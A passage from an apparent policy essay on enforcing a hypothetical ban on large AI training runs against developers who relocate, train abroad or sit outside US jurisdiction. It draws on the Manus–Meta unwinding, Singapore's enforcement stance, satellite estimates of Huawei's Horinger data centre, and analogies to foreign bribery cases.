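The same government has been permissive about chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million H200 chips exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A government that allows such exports might also let a company relocate.

Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and keep foreigners dependent on American technology, and that the government can stop the sales later. A developer that left would take its profits with it and be hard to bring back. The point about profits is convincing, but the point about stopping later is weaker because chips already in Chinese data centres stay there.

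Data centres abroad are a bigger difficulty. Export controls cannot stop Norland from renting chips that are already in Malaysia or the Gulf. If an American company runs the data centre, the government can still reach Norland through that company. Norland would have fairly few other data centres to choose from. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, leaving a tenth for everyone else. But those figures are from early 2025, and old hardware quickly becomes less important. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the largest data centre in two years will have more than ten times the computing power of today's largest. The government's leverage over Norland would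 then depend mainly on who gets the new chips.

Model files are easier to move than chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Redwood Research writes that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. For model files, however, the government would first have to issue an order, and Norland's lawyers would point to the emergency law's exemption for "informational materials". In 2020 a federal judge blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption.

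Norland could also leave gradually, by opening a research office in London, putting each new data centre abroad and, after three years, moving its headquarters to where most of the work already was. Redwood Research expects a backlash against this as well, but no single step would attract as much press coverage as a sudden departure. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the next administration rescinded it.

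The argument is strong against a sudden departure, and it makes threats to leave less believable. But it applies only to the United States, since Britain could not cut a departing company off from chips or dollars. Political will may also backfire, because a government determined to keep its developers could do so by dropping the ban. Norland's best threat might then be that a foreign rival will win, which it could make without relocating.

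### Researchers leave and start again

Ten of Norland's senior researchers resign, move to a permissive state and found a company there with money from a sovereign wealth fund. They take no files and rent chips from a local operator. In a somewhat similar case in 2023, three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French developer Mistral and no government objected, but they were French and already worked in Paris.

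The assumed ban follows the American citizens in the group, but many researchers at American laboratories are foreigners. Once they left, the ban would cover them only if they worked for someone it covered. Trade secrets law helps only if somebody took secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets while he was setting up a company in China. He was still in California when they charged him, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

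China has shown that a home state can block a company's sale even after the company moves its office abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own), began in Beijing and moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta said it was buying the company. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, but China blocked the purchase, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

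On 8 January 2026, days after Meta completed its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion, China's commerce ministry announced a review (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). Officials noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and they reportedly barred its co-founders from leaving the country, according to Fortune (2026). The foreign ministry said in March that it knew of no such ban. On 27 April, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw.

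Meta maintained that the purchase was legal, but it gave way. From early June it kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus then announced that it would delete data that some users had generated since 29 December, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, under its founders. Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, had reportedly bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

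China did not need a foreign court for this, because the founders were within its borders and about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from advertisers in China. China seems to have undone only the sale. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, the chief executive told staff in August that he would soon return to Singapore, and regulators had said that Manus could carry on normally after the separation. China had not publicly objected to the company's move itself in 2025.

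A democracy would find this hard to copy. American courts can take a defendant's passport, and the State Department can revoke one on national security grounds, but neither can keep an engineer in the country just because of what the engineer knows. Undoing the sale also took almost eight months from the start of the review. Norland's former researchers could finish several training runs in that time, and buying back shares would not undo them.

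#### What a respectable host will do

Singapore neither helped China nor obstructed it. One of its ministers said in July that China had broken no local law, and that a company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). This neutrality is better for a home state than open resistance, but the home state has to act before the researchers leave.

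Singapore's position is less helpful once they have arrived. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) states that Singapore enforces only its own laws, although it does not condone companies that use it to get round other countries' laws. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (2026) adds that a foreign state may not enforce its law in Singapore without consent, and that Singapore helps foreign investigations where its own law allows.

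Two cases show the difference this makes. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, over false statements about where computer servers would end up. Many people suspected a link to smuggled Nvidia chips, but the minister said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip and had nothing to do with American export controls (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025). In the other case, Keppel Offshore & Marine, a Singaporean rig builder that had paid $55 million in bribes in Brazil, settled with three countries in 2017, but the government later said it lacked the evidence to charge any individual (Bloomberg, *Singapore defends lack of charges in US$55mil bribery case*, 2023).

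A home state should therefore give such a host grounds to investigate under the host's own law. If chip suppliers required every buyer and large tenant to declare what they would train, a false declaration could be fraud in Singapore even if the training was legal there. The researchers could avoid the declaration by renting from an operator that didn't require one.

The group would be easy to notice, because the departure of ten senior researchers would be news within days and they would need months to raise money and find chips. But they commit no offence until training starts, and by then the evidence is in the host country, held by a local operator with no obligations to the United States. The best chance for the United States is to keep the operator from getting more chips.

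### A developer that was never inside

The fourth developer is Chinese, uses Chinese chips and has its government's support. It breaks no law that its government recognises. The ban does not cover it, and peer review will not shame the Chinese government into passing one that does.

Other countries can at least see what it builds. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat these could remove, and so how much power the chips inside could use. They identified which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

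They estimated Horinger's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or 3 to 12 per cent across the range. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

One site is a poor measure of a whole country. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, but those figures include ordinary data centres with few AI chips. The gap in AI chips looks much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report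 that Z.ai, a developer on an American export blacklist, has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips. Z.ai had switched on only part of the site by July.

The ban has a fixed threshold, so seven per cent is less reassuring than it sounds. At the same 40 per cent of top speed, Horinger could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or in ten weeks if Huawei's chips ran half as efficiently. The site reached its present size in August 2026, two years after a Google data centre in Nebraska held the world record with about the same computing power. Export controls seem to have delayed the largest sites by roughly two years. That delay is useful if the most dangerous models need record amounts of computing power, but much less useful if a model above the threshold is already dangerous.

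Satellites also cannot show what the chips are doing. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. Other governments therefore had well over a year's notice of the site, but they would have no notice of a particular training run there. The logs belong to Huawei, and Chinese law forbids it to give them to foreign investigators without permission.

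An arrest would require an executive to travel. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, in Vancouver at the request of the United States, which accused her of lying to a bank about business in Iran. Canada no longer had similar sanctions, but a Canadian judge held that the alleged conduct amounted to fraud, which is a crime in both countries. China detained two Canadians within days of the arrest. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng reached a deferred prosecution agreement. The case shows that an executive can be arrested for lying about business that the arresting country does not itself prohibit. It also shows that making such an arrest may put that country's own citizens at risk. A similar charge would not be available against a developer that never deals with foreign banks or suppliers.

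That leaves the supply of foreign chips, which the home state controls and has partly reopened, and negotiation with the Chinese government.

### Which bribery cases they resemble

| | American company, servers abroad | Whole company leaves | Researchers start again | Native developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best link | Nationality of the company and the cloud operator | Chips, banks and emergency powers | Nationality, for citizens only | Chips, if it still needs foreign ones |
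| Who notices | Cloud company | Almost everyone | The press, then chip suppliers | Satellite analysts, who see the site but not the run |
| Who has the evidence | Headquarters and the cloud company | The company, at home until it leaves | The new company and a local operator | The developer and its government |
| Arrests | Likely | Likely before departure | Only if they travel | Very unlikely |
| Help from the host | Hardly needed | Unlikely, but hardly needed | Only if they break local law | None |
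| Action before the harm | Probably, if the contract triggers a check | Probably, except for copied files | Doubtful | Only delay |
| Closest bribery case | BizJet | Alstom | Hoskins | Chinese bribes that China ignores |

The American company that trains its models abroad resembles the companies in the bribery cases that prosecutors won. BizJet, for example, was within easy reach of prosecutors and settled. But Jensen, its sales manager, avoided arrest for years, so these cases are better evidence that prosecutors can punish a company than that they can stop anyone in time.

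Nobody has had to stop a company from moving abroad to pay bribes. Alstom comes closest, because American prosecutors could still reach it after it left the New York exchange. A departing frontier developer would leave even more behind. The government would also act beforehand, through licences and orders, without having to prove a crime to a jury.

The foreign researchers are much like Hoskins, whom prosecutors could convict only by tracing money from Connecticut. Researchers with Gulf funding and a local landlord may not have even that financial link to the United States. Their American colleagues are more like Jensen, guilty under the law but free until they enter a country that will arrest them.

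The Chinese developer resembles a Chinese company with no American listing, bank or partner, which can bribe a minister in a third country with little fear of prosecution in either China or the United States.
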